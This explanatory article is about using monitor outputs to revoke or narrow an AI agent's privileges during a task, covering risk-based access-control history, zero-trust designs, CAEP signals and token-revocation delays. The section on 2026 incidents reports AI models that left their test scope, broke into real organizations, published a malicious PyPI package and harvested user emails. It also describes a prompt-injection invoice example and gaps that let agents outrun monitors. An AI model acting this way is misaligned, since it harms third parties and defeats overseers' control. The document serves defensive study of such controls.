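# Using monitor outputs to reduce an AI agent's privileges during a task

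## What does it mean for a monitor to change an agent's privileges?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. The model only produces text, but some of that text consists of structured requests, known as tool calls, to do things like send an email, run a command or search a database. The surrounding software carries out each request and returns the result to the model for the next step. An agent's privileges are the things it may do through tool calls, such as reading a mailbox or making payments up to a limit. Whoever deploys the agent usually sets its privileges before the task starts, and the agent keeps them until it finishes.

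A monitor is any system that watches an agent and reports on its behaviour. People can read those reports after the task, as an auditor would. The system that controls the agent's access can also use them while the task is still running to remove some of the agent's privileges. Risk-adaptive authorization is access control in which decisions change with the estimated risk.

Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security. The *privilege* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a privilege as a right that permits an entity access to something otherwise restricted. The definitions in NIST's *authorization* entry include both a right that someone has granted and the process of verifying a requested action. An agent that received its permissions on Monday has authorization in the first sense all week, but it needs authorization in the second sense for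 every tool call, which gives a monitor a chance to intervene.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for authorizing each call separately instead of granting broad trust at the outset. It also distinguishes authorization from authentication, which only establishes who is asking. An agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a particular request. For example, an agent reads a mailbox on its user's authority, but strangers can write to it, so the mailbox both needs protection and can contain hostile instructions. Such instructions, hidden in content an agent reads and meant to make it serve someone other than its user, are called prompt injection.

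### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company runs an agent that processes supplier invoices. The agent is allowed to read the accounts mailbox, read web pages, write to the ledger, send email, and make payments of up to $5,000 each. Today it has a batch of 40 invoices to process. It handles 18 of them correctly, reading the email, looking up the supplier where necessary, recording the amount, paying, and emailing a confirmation.

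The nineteenth email appears to come from a regular supplier. It contains an ordinary invoice, followed by white text on a white background that the agent reads but a human would miss. The hidden text tells the agent to pay $4,800 to a new bank account and email a copy of the ledger to an address outside the company. The agent has 21 more invoices to process after this one.

The agent's permissions allow this, because the payment is under the limit and the agent may send mail to anyone. The company was not careless in setting these permissions. NIST's *least privilege* entry gives the usual advice, that a user or process should have only the minimum access its assigned tasks need, and processing the whole batch requires paying and mailing. Reading one suspicious mail, however, requires only read access. Permissions fixed in advance have to cover every step the task might require, so they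 are too broad for nearly all the steps the agent actually takes.

Another problem is that engineers designed access control for people. Human users often hold privileges broad enough to do serious damage. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) explains that this has been tolerable because most people act in good faith, the prospect of an audit deters many of the others, and everyone works at a limited speed. An audit does not deter an agent in this way, and an agent acts at machine speed. The paper also points out that permitted actions can accumulate into harm. In its example, an injected log entry induces an agent to restart a service repeatedly. Each restart passes the check because the agent is allowed to restart that service, but the service stays down. Similarly, the invoice agent could make ten payments of $4,800, each within the $5,000 limit, and spend $48,000 in total.

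A better fixed rule would solve part of this problem. If the agent could pay only accounts already on file, it couldn't send the $4,800, even without a monitor. Rules like that work when somebody foresaw the problem and the exception (a supplier that really has changed banks) is rare enough to send to a human. The argument for a monitor depends on the other cases, where nobody foresaw the problem or exceptions are too common to send to a human.

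### From a score to the next tool call

Acting on a monitor's output takes four steps, which repeat for as long as the agent runs. In the invoice case, with invented numbers, they go like this:

1. The monitor scores what the agent has done or is about to do. After the nineteenth mail the agent proposes a payment to an unknown account, and the monitor returns 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The score updates an estimate of how risky the session has become. A monitor output that feeds such an estimate is a risk signal. Eighteen uneventful invoices had kept the estimate low; now it jumps.
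3. The policy decision point, the component that decides whether to allow access, maps the new estimate to a set of privileges. At this level of risk the agent may read mail and web pages and write to the ledger. It may no longer pay or send mail.
4. The policy enforcement point, which sits in the path of every request, applies that set to the next tool call. The payment never reaches the bank. The agent learns of the refusal, does something else, and the monitor scores that too.

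The names in the last two steps come from conventional access control. NIST's *Glossary* lists them among its terms for zero trust, an approach to network security in which trust needs continual re-evaluation. For agents, it matters that the engine inside the decision point can revoke access as well as grant or deny requests for it. Revoking access means withdrawing a privilege, credential or session before it would have expired.

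It is easy to run the second and third steps together, as if a risk score were already a decision. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, keep them apart. Their policy takes estimates of an agent's trustworthiness *T*, its stability *S* and the risk of its situation *R*, each between 0 and 1, and combines them into a readiness score:

*g* = 0.5*T* + 0.3*S* − 0.2*R*

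Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the score into six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. An agent with *T* = 0.70, *S* = 0.75 and *R* = 0.20 scores 0.535, which puts it at level 3. If the estimates change to *T* = 0.40, *S* = 0.60 and *R* = 0.70, the score falls to 0.24, which is in the range for level 1. Because the score has dropped by more than 0.10 in a single step, the policy lowers the agent to level 1 at once. Regaining authority is slower, since the agent needs three consecutive readings of at least 0.40 to move up one level.

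This policy can lower an agent's level only when its score drops suddenly, so an agent whose score declines in small steps keeps its authority however low the score falls. In simulations where the decline took between 5 and 20 steps, Shihab and colleagues found that agents held more authority than their scores supported for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 steps examined, compared with 0.8 steps when the decline was abrupt. Both cases used the same kind of estimates, so the difference came from the rule that turned those estimates into authority. The experiment involved no real agent, and its levels had no concrete permissions attached. Anyone deploying such a system would still have to decide what each level permits, for example that an agent at level 1 can't make payments.

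That policy can also raise an agent's level when the readings are good. Other designs forbid this. *AIRGuard* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions before they run, uses a risk label of low, ambiguous or high to decide how strictly to treat an action. It can block an action with a high label or send it to an isolated environment, but a low label cannot authorize something that the task or the policy did not already allow. Extended from single actions to privileges, this becomes a remove-only rule, under which risk signals may take privileges away but never add any. An attacker who tricks the monitor into reporting low risk would then gain no privileges beyond those the agent had at the start.

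### Blocking, narrowing and ending

If the monitor catches the $4,800 payment, the system can respond in three quite different ways. Discussions of agent security often call all of them "stopping" the agent.

Blocking stops one tool call and leaves the agent's privileges unchanged. After the enforcement point refuses the payment, the agent can still try two payments of $2,400, or go on to the second instruction and mail out the ledger. Du and colleagues' system mostly works this way. When a call breaks an explicit rule, such as a limit on who may receive mail, the system blocks it and reports the rule to the agent. When the agent has only made more calls or used more text than similar tasks usually need, the system holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then multiplies the threshold by 1.5 to avoid interrupting again immediately. The running count carries over from call to call,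 but the set of tools the agent may use does not shrink.

Narrowing removes or limits some of the agent's privileges from then on and leaves the rest. The invoice agent might lose the ability to make payments and send mail but keep access to the ledger, so that it can record the remaining 21 invoices for a human to pay. Without outgoing mail, it can't carry out the second instruction in the hidden text, even if the monitor never detects that instruction. Narrowing could instead lower the agent's payment limit from $5,000 to $100.

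Ending the task closes the session and withdraws the agent's credentials. This gives the most protection from that point on, but it abandons the 21 invoices and any ledger work the agent had half finished.

A series of blocks can look like narrowing from outside, but blocking requires the monitor to catch every harmful call. If a monitor catches nine in ten harmful calls and an agent makes ten independent attempts, the monitor will catch all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10). With narrowing, one catch protects against every later attempt that needs the same privilege. Real attempts by one agent resemble one another, so the true figure could be far from 35%, but the monitor still has to be right less often with narrowing. False alarms do more harm with narrowing, because a mistaken block stops one action, while a mistaken narrowing hampers the agent for the rest of the task.

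### The 2026 misconfiguration incidents

Accidents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrate these differences. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first reported three of them on July 30, and a fourth came to light in August. In each, a model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, a test in which it must break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment gave it access without Anthropic or the partner knowing. The models then broke into real organizations' systems.

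The models had a privilege that nobody had meant to give them, and no monitor could take it away. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

The action numbers in Anthropic's longer assessment of September 9 show that there would have been much more time to act on a live signal in some incidents than in others. Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet at action 30. By about action 67, it had settled on a plan to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, under a name that the fictional company's instructions told staff to install. It then spent more than 1,300 actions finding an email address and registering an account before it published anything. Claude Opus 4.7 gave far less warning. It attacked its proper target for some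 1,800 actions, came across a real company with nearly the same name, and within 50 actions had downloaded the email addresses of all the company's users.

Anthropic replayed three of the incidents through monitors that had not been running at the time. Auto mode, a blocking system in its coding product, checks each proposed action, denies the dangerous ones and lets the agent continue. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's, and 7% of those of an unreleased research model. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to approve the action, but this only helps if the user is watching.

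The classifiers that guard Anthropic's released models against misuse in cyberattacks would have stopped all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens (fragments of words), because the instructions describe an attack and a single flag is enough to end a session. Anthropic does not use these classifiers in such tests because they would end the exercise too early. Since the incidents, it has built a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the monitor detects either, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic reports that it reliably catches the behaviour in the incidents, which is encouraging, although the company designed it with those incidents in mind.

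None of these systems narrows the agent's privileges. Doing so would have meant cutting Mythos 5's connection to the outside at action 30 and letting it carry on with the fictional company. One of Anthropic's experiments suggests why removing the privilege would be more reliable than a warning. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when three of its own turns had come in between. A closed connection would hold even if the agent stopped heeding the reminder. In the fourth incident, the right response was to end the session rather than narrow privileges. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and then tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running.

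Live monitoring could not have prevented everything that went wrong. A monitor judges actions against an assumption about the agent's task, and here that assumption was part of the problem. Anthropic thinks auto mode let most of the research model's actions through because the run looked like an ordinary exercise, and the monitor had instructions to leave ordinary exercises alone. Revoking privileges also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. PyPI removed the malicious package within about an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it, and one had leaked the credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, which required a correct setting before the run rather than a monitor.

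## Has access been tied to a live risk estimate before?

Security researchers have proposed tying access to estimates of risk since at least 2004, mostly so that people could see more than fixed rules allowed. The best-known early proposal came in *Horizontal Integration*, a report on classified information written for the Department of Defense by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. Under the usual rules, someone with a Secret clearance may read only documents marked Secret or lower, whatever the circumstances.

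JASON found the military working around those rules. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) reported that imagery from Predator drones in Iraq stayed outside the classification system, under improvised protection. The panel thought minimizing risk was the wrong goal and proposed deciding how many secret documents the country could tolerate losing in a year. The limit has to be above zero, because every operation carries some risk. Information should then flow more freely until expected losses reach that limit.

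The risk of each access would depend on how it happened. In an example quoted in The Washington Times (2004), showing a cleared person a document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving them a paper copy. JASON also complained that nobody could adjust the trade-off between security and operational needs. J. William Leonard, who oversaw government secrecy, broadly agreed with the critique but said that since September 11, 2001, agencies had gained more freedom to share secrets in emergencies.

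The US National Security Agency worked on a similar idea called risk-adaptable access control (RAdAC). In *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, slides for a NIST workshop on managing privileges, McGraw (2009) asked whether accomplishing a mission matters more than preserving the controls on information. *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, a paper on the same model, describes the procedure. For each request, the system estimates the security risk from the trustworthiness of the person, the strength of the computers involved, the threats around them, and the value and access history of the information. It then compares this estimate with the level of risk the policy accepts. Even if the risk is acceptable, the policy may require evidence of operational need, meaning how far a mission depends on sharing the information. If the risk is too high, a strong enough need may override it. The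 system then records the decision and its rationale to improve later decisions.

The weights can change with the situation. Access might tighten during a cyberattack on the organization, while soldiers under heavy fire might get a document despite the risk of a leak. This is a live risk estimate, but RAdAC also lets operational need override the risk, which is the opposite of a remove-only rule and would be dangerous for an AI agent. An attacker can hide text in an email claiming that a payment is urgent, and the invoice agent may pass that on as an operational need. RAdAC allows for another person to vouch for the need, and an agent's system would have to require this.

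### Fuzzy Multi-Level Security

Neither JASON nor the RAdAC paper gives a formula for the risk. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, a project of IBM and the US Department of Defense, worked one out. They started from traditional multi-level security, in which a person may read a document if the person's clearance is at least as high as the document's sensitivity and covers all its subject categories. In effect, this treats the probability of a leak as 0 when the person qualifies and 1 when they don't. Cheng and colleagues replaced those two values with a continuous scale and defined risk as an expected loss:

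risk = value of the information × probability of unauthorized disclosure

The value is *a*^*o*, where *o* is the document's sensitivity level and *a* is a number greater than 1. With *a* = 10, each level is worth ten times the one below. The probability has two parts. *P*₁ is the probability that the person gives in to temptation and leaks the document, and *P*₂ covers an accidental slip. The formula for combining them treats the two as independent:

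*P* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ − *P*₁*P*₂

To get *P*₁, they first calculate a temptation index from the document's level *o* and the person's clearance level *s*:

*TI* = *a*^(*o* − *s*) / (*m* − *o*)

Temptation rises with the sensitivity of the document and falls with the trustworthiness of the person, but never reaches zero. The constant *m* lies above the highest level that the system handles. As *o* approaches *m*, the index grows without limit, because Cheng and colleagues thought that a machine should not decide on access to anything so sensitive. An S-shaped curve then converts the index into a probability:

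*P*₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*TI* − *mid*)))

Here *mid* is the index at which the probability is one half, and *k* sets the steepness of the curve. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with *a* = 10, *m* = 11, *k* = 1 and *mid* = 3. Suppose a person with level 4 clearance asks for a level 5 document, a request the traditional rule would refuse. The index is 10/6, or 1.667, and *P*₁ is 0.2086. The document is worth 10^5 (100,000) units, so the risk is 20,860 units if *P*₂ is zero.

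A decision also requires boundaries. Below a soft boundary, the system always allows access, and above a hard boundary it always denies it. Between them lie one or more bands in which the system allows access but takes precautions. With invented boundaries at 10,000 and 50,000 units, requests for the same document would turn out as follows:

| Clearance level | Temptation index | *P*₁ | Risk in units | Decision |
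|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.67 | 1.000 | 100,000 | Deny |
| 4 | 1.667 | 0.209 | 20,860 | Allow with precautions |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.056 | 5,555 | Allow |
| 6 | 0.017 | 0.048 | 4,818 | Allow |

The accidental part, *P*₂, depends on how much the person needs information in the document's category. The model represents this need as the person's degree of membership *u* in the category, and the document's relevance as its degree of membership *v*. The index of the organization's willingness to accept a slip is *b*^(*u* − *v*) / (*M* − *u*), where *M* is the highest possible membership and *b* is greater than 1. A second S-shaped curve converts this index into a willingness *w* between 0 and 1. *P*₂ is then *P*c(1 − *w*), where *P*c is the probability of a slip in the category. For a document in several categories, the model uses the largest result. If *P*c is 0.3 and *w* is 0.6, *P*₂ is 0.12,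 which raises the combined probability for the level 4 reader to 0.304 and the risk to about 30,360 units.

Each person has a risk budget, which works like a credit limit. Access in a middle band uses up an amount equal to the difference between its risk and the soft boundary. In the simpler case without *P*₂, each document would use 10,860 units of the level 4 reader's budget, so a budget of 50,000 would cover four documents but not a fifth. Managers would periodically compare what people had achieved with the risk they had used, and reward good returns. The precautions include closer auditing, running the user's software in isolation, and slowing the flow of information. They also include restricting the user's later access because of what the system has already granted, which amounts to narrowing.

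The probabilities come from a formula, not from measurements. With the example settings, *P*₁ never falls below 0.047, even when the most trusted person reads the least sensitive document. The scale is also very steep. A person with level 10 clearance may read a level 10 document under the traditional rule, yet the formula puts the risk at 1.19 billion units. A hard boundary high enough to permit this would also permit someone with level 1 clearance to read a level 9 document, whose risk is only 1 billion units even if a leak is certain. An organization would need different limits for different people, or less extreme parameters.

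In this model, risk changes when someone edits the labels, and the decision changes when a security officer moves the boundaries or a person runs out of budget. *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity* (Clark, Tapiador and colleagues, 2010) covers security labels that are uncertain or vary over time. But the 2007 formula doesn't update a person's trustworthiness based on their observed behavior, as a monitor's output would.

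Cheng and colleagues also gave this flexibility only to humans. In their prototype, part of an IBM system for analysing large streams of data, the analysis programs followed strict rules that never let them read above their level. Such rules exist partly to contain faulty or malicious software. An AI agent is software, but it needs some of the discretion that their model reserved for people.

### Buying and selling risk

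JASON suggested measuring risk in tokens. According to Cheng and colleagues, one token in JASON's example stood for the risk of an average person with Secret clearance viewing one document on screen for a day. Managers could hand out tokens in advance, approve requests one by one, or pass tokens down the hierarchy. In *Trading in Risk*, Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007) argued for using a market to allocate them instead.

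In Molloy and colleagues' design, the organization limits the number of tokens it issues to match the total risk it is willing to bear. An employee who asks for a document receives a price in tokens. If the price is too high, the employee can ask for a less risky kind of access, such as viewing the document on screen, or use an internal currency to bid for more tokens. Someone who expects a large benefit from a risky document should outbid a colleague who expects little. In simulations, the market balanced benefit and risk better than allocation in advance or traditional multi-level security, which does not measure total risk.

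The simulations assumed that employees behave rationally and selfishly, and that the organization can estimate benefits, risks and damage within reasonable bounds. They therefore can't answer the critics' main doubt, which was whether anyone could make such estimates. Molloy and colleagues also acknowledged other dangers, including employees who hoard tokens so that others can't work, and spies who buy access with outside money. The budget is easier to apply to AI agents than the market is, because it isn't obvious that a bonus in corporate currency would motivate an agent.

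### Rights that end partway through

Some older access-control models remove rights based on past actions, without estimating risk. In 1977, Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation described a low-water-mark rule for protecting data from corruption. Every program and piece of data has an integrity level. When a program reads less trustworthy data, its level drops to match, and it can no longer modify anything above that level. Reading more trustworthy data later doesn't restore its original level.

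This rule would have stopped the invoice agent's $4,800 payment even if nothing had detected the hidden text. The email came from outside, so reading it would have lowered the agent's level and removed its ability to pay. But the agent would have lost that ability after reading the first invoice, because all 40 came from outside. Revoking privileges only when a monitor flags an email as suspicious would let the agent finish more of its work, but safety would then depend on the monitor being right.

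David Brewer and Michael Nash published the Chinese Wall model in 1989 to address conflicts of interest. A consultant may start with any bank's confidential files, but opening them blocks access to the files of competing banks. An agent that compares suppliers' bids could lose access in the same way. Both models only remove rights and depend on facts that a computer can check with certainty, such as which file someone opened.

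Usage control, or UCON, is a more general framework that Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu set out in 2004. It can keep checking while someone is using a resource and revoke access midway, whereas conventional access control checks only the initial request. The checks cover attributes of the user and the resource, which can change as a result of use, duties that the user must keep performing, and conditions such as the time of day. In one of their examples, only ten people may use a resource at once, and when an eleventh arrives, the system can end the session of whoever has been idle longest.

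A monitor's risk score would fit into UCON as another attribute. If the score crosses a limit during the task, the check fails and the agent loses the privilege. UCON determines when to check the score, but the score and the limit have to come from elsewhere. The same is true of zero-trust systems.

### Why few organizations adopted it

Du and colleagues say that quantified risk has had limited use in access control, and suggest that conventional methods, such as giving people the permissions of their job role, balanced security and usefulness well enough for humans. The earlier papers contain other likely reasons for the limited use. The RAdAC paper predicted legal and cultural resistance to giving secrets to people without clearance. RAdAC also required reliable data about every person and computer, machine-readable policies, and almost instant decisions. *Risk-based access control systems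 built on fuzzy inferences* warns that estimating risk may take too long in a large system, and that malicious users may do damage before the precautions take effect.

Risk budgets also make security harder to verify. An auditor of a conventional system can ask whether an employee may open a file and get a yes or no. Molloy and colleagues concede that under a risk budget the answer is usually "yes, if enough tokens remain." They reply that an auditor of a conventional system can't find out how much risk everyone may take in total.

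Secrecy News pointed out that JASON's report did not examine how the existing rules served the agencies that ran them, or what would stand in the way of replacing them. The report's general attitude toward risk did spread. In guidance later reported by the Federation of American Scientists, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told agencies to manage risk rather than eliminate it when deciding what to classify. That guidance covers document classification and does not adjust anyone's access from moment to moment.

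A modest form of live risk assessment did become common in ordinary computing. Many websites ask for an extra code when someone logs in from an unfamiliar device. A false alarm usually delays the user by a few seconds, and the site's operator doesn't have to put a value on everything in the account. A false alarm that takes away an agent's access to payments in the middle of a batch is more disruptive.

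### Whether agents change the balance

Du and colleagues argue that quantified risk is worth another try because AI agents act autonomously, at machine speed and in long sequences. The last reason is the most convincing. Cheng and colleagues noted that multi-level security had never satisfactorily handled aggregation, where a series of permitted reads produces a collection more sensitive than any single item. A running total addresses this problem. If the invoice agent could spend at most $20,000 a day, it could make four payments of $4,800 but not ten. This cap is a fixed rule, though, which requires adding up payments but not estimating how likely the agent is to misbehave.

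Agents act too quickly for a human to approve every step, which favours automatic control. A slow risk calculation may also matter less, since an agent's own model often takes seconds to produce the next action. The older designs suit autonomous agents less well because they relied partly on audits and rewards. Agents need controls that depend on neither, such as isolation, hard caps and the removal of privileges. The legal objection to RAdAC largely disappears if privileges can only be removed, because nobody gains access that the original permissions withheld. The same would be true for human users.

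Risk is still hard to estimate. Cheng and colleagues argue that every access policy is already a guess about the future, and that their formula needs only a consistent ranking of which accesses are more likely to lead to misuse. People can assign probabilities to the ranking by intuition and adjust them with experience. But a risk budget also requires the sizes of the risks, because someone has to decide whether one risky action should use as much of the budget as four safer ones.

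Molloy and colleagues reply that limiting the number of tokens limits the damage even when the calculations are inaccurate. But that limit could be much higher than intended. If each token permits ten times as much expected damage as its designers thought, so does the whole budget. One hidden instruction could also fool every copy of an agent on the same day, so the losses would arrive together even if the average loss were no higher than budgeted. Cheng and colleagues suggested taking the variance of losses into account as well as the average, which seems more pressing for agents than for a staff of different people.

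Normal activity is easier to establish for agents than for people, because a company can log every tool call and run the same agent on similar tasks many times. Du and colleagues' system uses such records to set limits on calls and text. These limits measure how unusual the activity is, without estimating how likely or how severe any harm would be. For example, one extra payment of $4,800 would hardly stand out in a batch of 40 invoices. Du and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to identify and validate the relevant risks for each application, and that their system has less to work with when a tool accepts free-form commands.

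## How do zero-trust systems change access during a session?

Zero-trust systems do not trust a request just because it comes from inside the organization. Older designs guarded the edge of the network and largely trusted whatever was within it, so an intruder who got past the edge could move from machine to machine. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's guide to the subject, assume instead that an attacker is already inside. The system therefore has to keep re-evaluating trust during a session, the period of access that follows a sign-in. Unlike most earlier proposals for risk-based access, this one is now used in ordinary office software.

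### How the policy engine decides

In this design, the policy decision point has two parts. The policy engine decides whether to allow access, and the policy administrator carries out the decision. The administrator issues the credential for a session and sends commands to the policy enforcement point, which opens and closes the connection. If the engine withdraws an earlier approval, the administrator signals the enforcement point to close the connection. The administrator can also pause a session until the user has signed in again. These components communicate over a control plane separate from the network that carries ordinary work. This separation matters for an agent that can run commands, because the agent might change its own permissions if it could reach the policy engine.

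Rose and colleagues compare the area behind an enforcement point to an airport terminal, where everyone past the security check is trusted equally. They advise making that area as small as possible by moving the checks close to each resource. If a company checked its invoice agent only when the agent started, the agent would stay trusted for the whole batch. With an enforcement point in front of each tool, the company could block the agent's access to payments and still let it use the ledger.

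The engine makes its decisions with a trust algorithm, whose inputs include the request, records about the user and device, past behaviour, the resource's requirements, and reports of current attacks. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition on a list. A score-based algorithm adds up the weighted inputs to get a confidence level and compares it with a threshold for the resource. If the confidence level is too low, the engine can refuse the request or narrow access, for example by allowing someone to read a file but not change it.

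The NIST guide gives no formula, but a simple one with invented weights shows how the choice of algorithm affects a monitor:

confidence = 0.4 × identity + 0.3 × device + 0.3 × behaviour

Suppose making payments requires a confidence of 0.8 and reading the ledger requires 0.5. Before the nineteenth email, the invoice agent scores 1 on every input, so its confidence is 1. The monitor then lowers the behaviour value to 0.2. Confidence falls to 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.06 = 0.76, so the agent can no longer make payments but can still read the ledger.

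That is the intended result, but the identity and device values don't change, because this is the company's own agent running on the company's server. Confidence therefore can't fall below 0.7, and any resource with a threshold of 0.7 or less stays open however badly the agent behaves. Weights that work well against stolen passwords can leave a behavioural monitor with very little influence. A criteria-based algorithm avoids this problem because failing the behaviour condition is enough to lose access, but this also means that a single false alarm can end access.

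Trust algorithms can also be singular or contextual. A singular algorithm evaluates each request on its own, which is fast but misses attacks that stay within a user's permissions. A contextual algorithm also considers recent history. In one of the guide's examples, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day, and the system raises an alert when the number passes 100. A contextual algorithm could detect the invoice agent's ten $4,800 payments in the same way. Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms where the infrastructure supports them. They also expect a tuning phase after installation, during which the system refuses some requests it should allow. Tuning might take longer for an agent whose batches vary from 40 invoices one day to 400 the next.

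The guide doesn't specify how often the engine should decide. Its definition of zero trust refers to decisions about each request, but under its principles access is granted for each session, and an evaluation made "sometime recently" may be enough. An organization's policy determines what triggers a new evaluation, such as the passage of time, a request for a new resource, or unusual activity.

### Sending a change of risk to other systems

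The invoice agent may use a mailbox from one company, a ledger from another, and a bank. If a monitor detects a problem, all three need to receive the warning. In 2020, Rose and colleagues noted that security products often lacked a common, open format for exchanging such information. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for signing in online, has since produced such a format, called the Shared Signals Framework.

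In this framework, a transmitter sends signed messages about security events to a receiver. The transmitter might be the company's identity provider (the service that signs its users in), and the receiver might be the ledger service. The receiver first requests a stream of messages from the transmitter. The transmitter then either pushes each message as soon as it has one or holds it until the receiver next checks for messages, which is known as polling. Polling adds a delay, so if the receiver polls once a minute, an agent making a call every two seconds could make 30 more calls before a message about a problem arrives.

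*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the messages about access during a session. It became final in August 2025 and covers "robotic users" as well as human ones. Three of its messages are especially relevant to agents.

A *session-revoked* message reports that a session has ended, so the receiver should stop honouring that session. For the invoice agent, this would end the task. A *token-claims-change* message reports a new value for a field in the user's credential. In the profile's example, the user's role becomes "ro-admin", presumably a read-only administrator. A similar message about the invoice agent could narrow its ledger access from writing to reading without ending the session.

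A *risk-level-change* message reports a change in someone's risk and leaves the response to the receiver. The transmitter can calculate the risk by any method, so a monitor's score could feed into it. But the message allows only three levels, LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH. If the company set the boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7, scores of 0.35 and 0.65 would both arrive as MEDIUM. The message also has no field for the monitor's confidence. The transmitter can add a reason, but only as free text, so a receiver from another vendor could not be expected to treat "suspected prompt injection" differently from "unknown device". The profile's own example is confusing, since it gives a password found in a data breach as the reason for lowering a user's risk from HIGH to LOW.

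The message must also include the type of entity the risk applies to, which can be a session. This is useful for agents. If one of ten copies of the invoice agent reads a malicious email, the company could mark that copy's session as high-risk and leave the other nine alone. A later message could lower the risk, and some receivers might then restore access. Under a remove-only rule, restoring access would require a human or a new session.

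Products from different vendors may not support all of this. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft from July, sets out the minimum that a product needs in order to work with others. It covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in whether a device complies with security policy, and a product has to support only one of these. It leaves out *token-claims-change* and *risk-level-change*. Two products that conform to the draft might therefore be able to end an agent's session together but not narrow its privileges or share its risk level, unless the companies involved agree to support those messages too.

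### How many calls fit into the delay

An agent keeps its access while the monitor detects the problem, while the message travels, and for as long afterwards as the service goes on accepting an old credential. The number of tool calls it can make in the meantime is

calls = (detection time + transmission time + remaining credential time) / time per call

The last delay comes from how cloud services check credentials. When a user or agent signs in, the identity provider issues an access token, a signed credential that states what its holder may do and when it expires. Each service checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the identity provider. This makes checks fast, but a service will keep accepting a token until it expires, even if the provider has withdrawn its approval. The holder also has a refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token when the old one expires.

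Microsoft Entra manages identities and access for Microsoft's customers. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), which describes tests by the security firm ERNW, reports that an existing access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens. Those steps only prevent the account from getting new access tokens. Microsoft tried shortening the life of its tokens and found that this made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

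Microsoft adopted continuous access evaluation, which is based on CAEP. Services such as Exchange, its email system, subscribe to important events in Entra, its identity service. For example, an account may be disabled, a password changed, access explicitly revoked, or a user found to be at high risk. When the service learns of an event, it refuses the user's old token, even if the token hasn't expired, and sends the user's software back to Entra for a new one. Entra then re-evaluates the user's access.

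Microsoft aims for this to happen almost immediately but warns that events may take up to 15 minutes to arrive. ERNW tested eight documented events at four services, triggering each event three times per service. After each trigger, it tried the old token every 10 seconds until the service refused it. The table lists how many tool calls an agent making one every two seconds could make during the delays ERNW measured and others that Microsoft documents.

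| What determines the delay | Delay | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Network-location rule, in ERNW's tests | 0 seconds | 0 |
| Most events at SharePoint and Teams, in ERNW's tests | 10–40 seconds | 5–20 |
| Finding of high user risk, often, in ERNW's tests | 2–5 minutes | 60–150 |
| Event propagation, upper figure in Microsoft's documentation | 15 minutes | 450 |
| Default token, with no revocation events | 1 hour | 1,800 |
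| Change to a policy or group, upper figure in Microsoft's documentation | 1 day | 43,200 |
| Longest-lived token, if no revocation event occurs | 28 hours | 50,400 |

Three measurements per case are too few for precise estimates, but the invoice agent works much faster than a 15-minute signal arrives. If the agent makes five calls per invoice, it needs 105 calls to process the 21 invoices left after the malicious email. At two seconds per call, that takes three and a half minutes, so the agent could finish the batch long before the signal arrived. Paying the attacker $4,800 and sending out the ledger would take two calls, or four seconds.

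Of the events ERNW tested, a finding of high risk is the most like a monitor's output, and it was consistently the slowest. ERNW attributes this to Entra having to calculate the risk before it can notify anyone. A monitor that waited for several suspicious actions before raising the risk level would also cause a delay.

The 28-hour tokens are a result of continuous access evaluation. Microsoft reasons that a token no longer needs to expire quickly when events can end access. But if no monitor notices that an agent is misbehaving, no event ends its access, and the longer token life gives it more time. Of the 33 services that ERNW found to support continuous access evaluation, only seven issued the longer tokens.

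In Microsoft's system, disabling an account or revoking its sessions usually takes effect within minutes, but changing its group membership can take up to a day. If a company controls payments through group membership, it can therefore end an agent's task much faster than it can remove only the agent's access to payments. For urgent changes, Microsoft advises administrators to revoke the user's existing sessions so that the updated policies apply immediately. A company could narrow an agent's access this way, provided the agent's software can request a new token after a refusal.

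Restoring access after a false alarm also takes time. If an administrator disables an account and immediately enables it again, access typically returns after 15 minutes in SharePoint and Teams, and after 35 to 40 minutes in Exchange. The invoice agent would be locked out of its mailbox for at least ten times as long as it needed to finish the batch.

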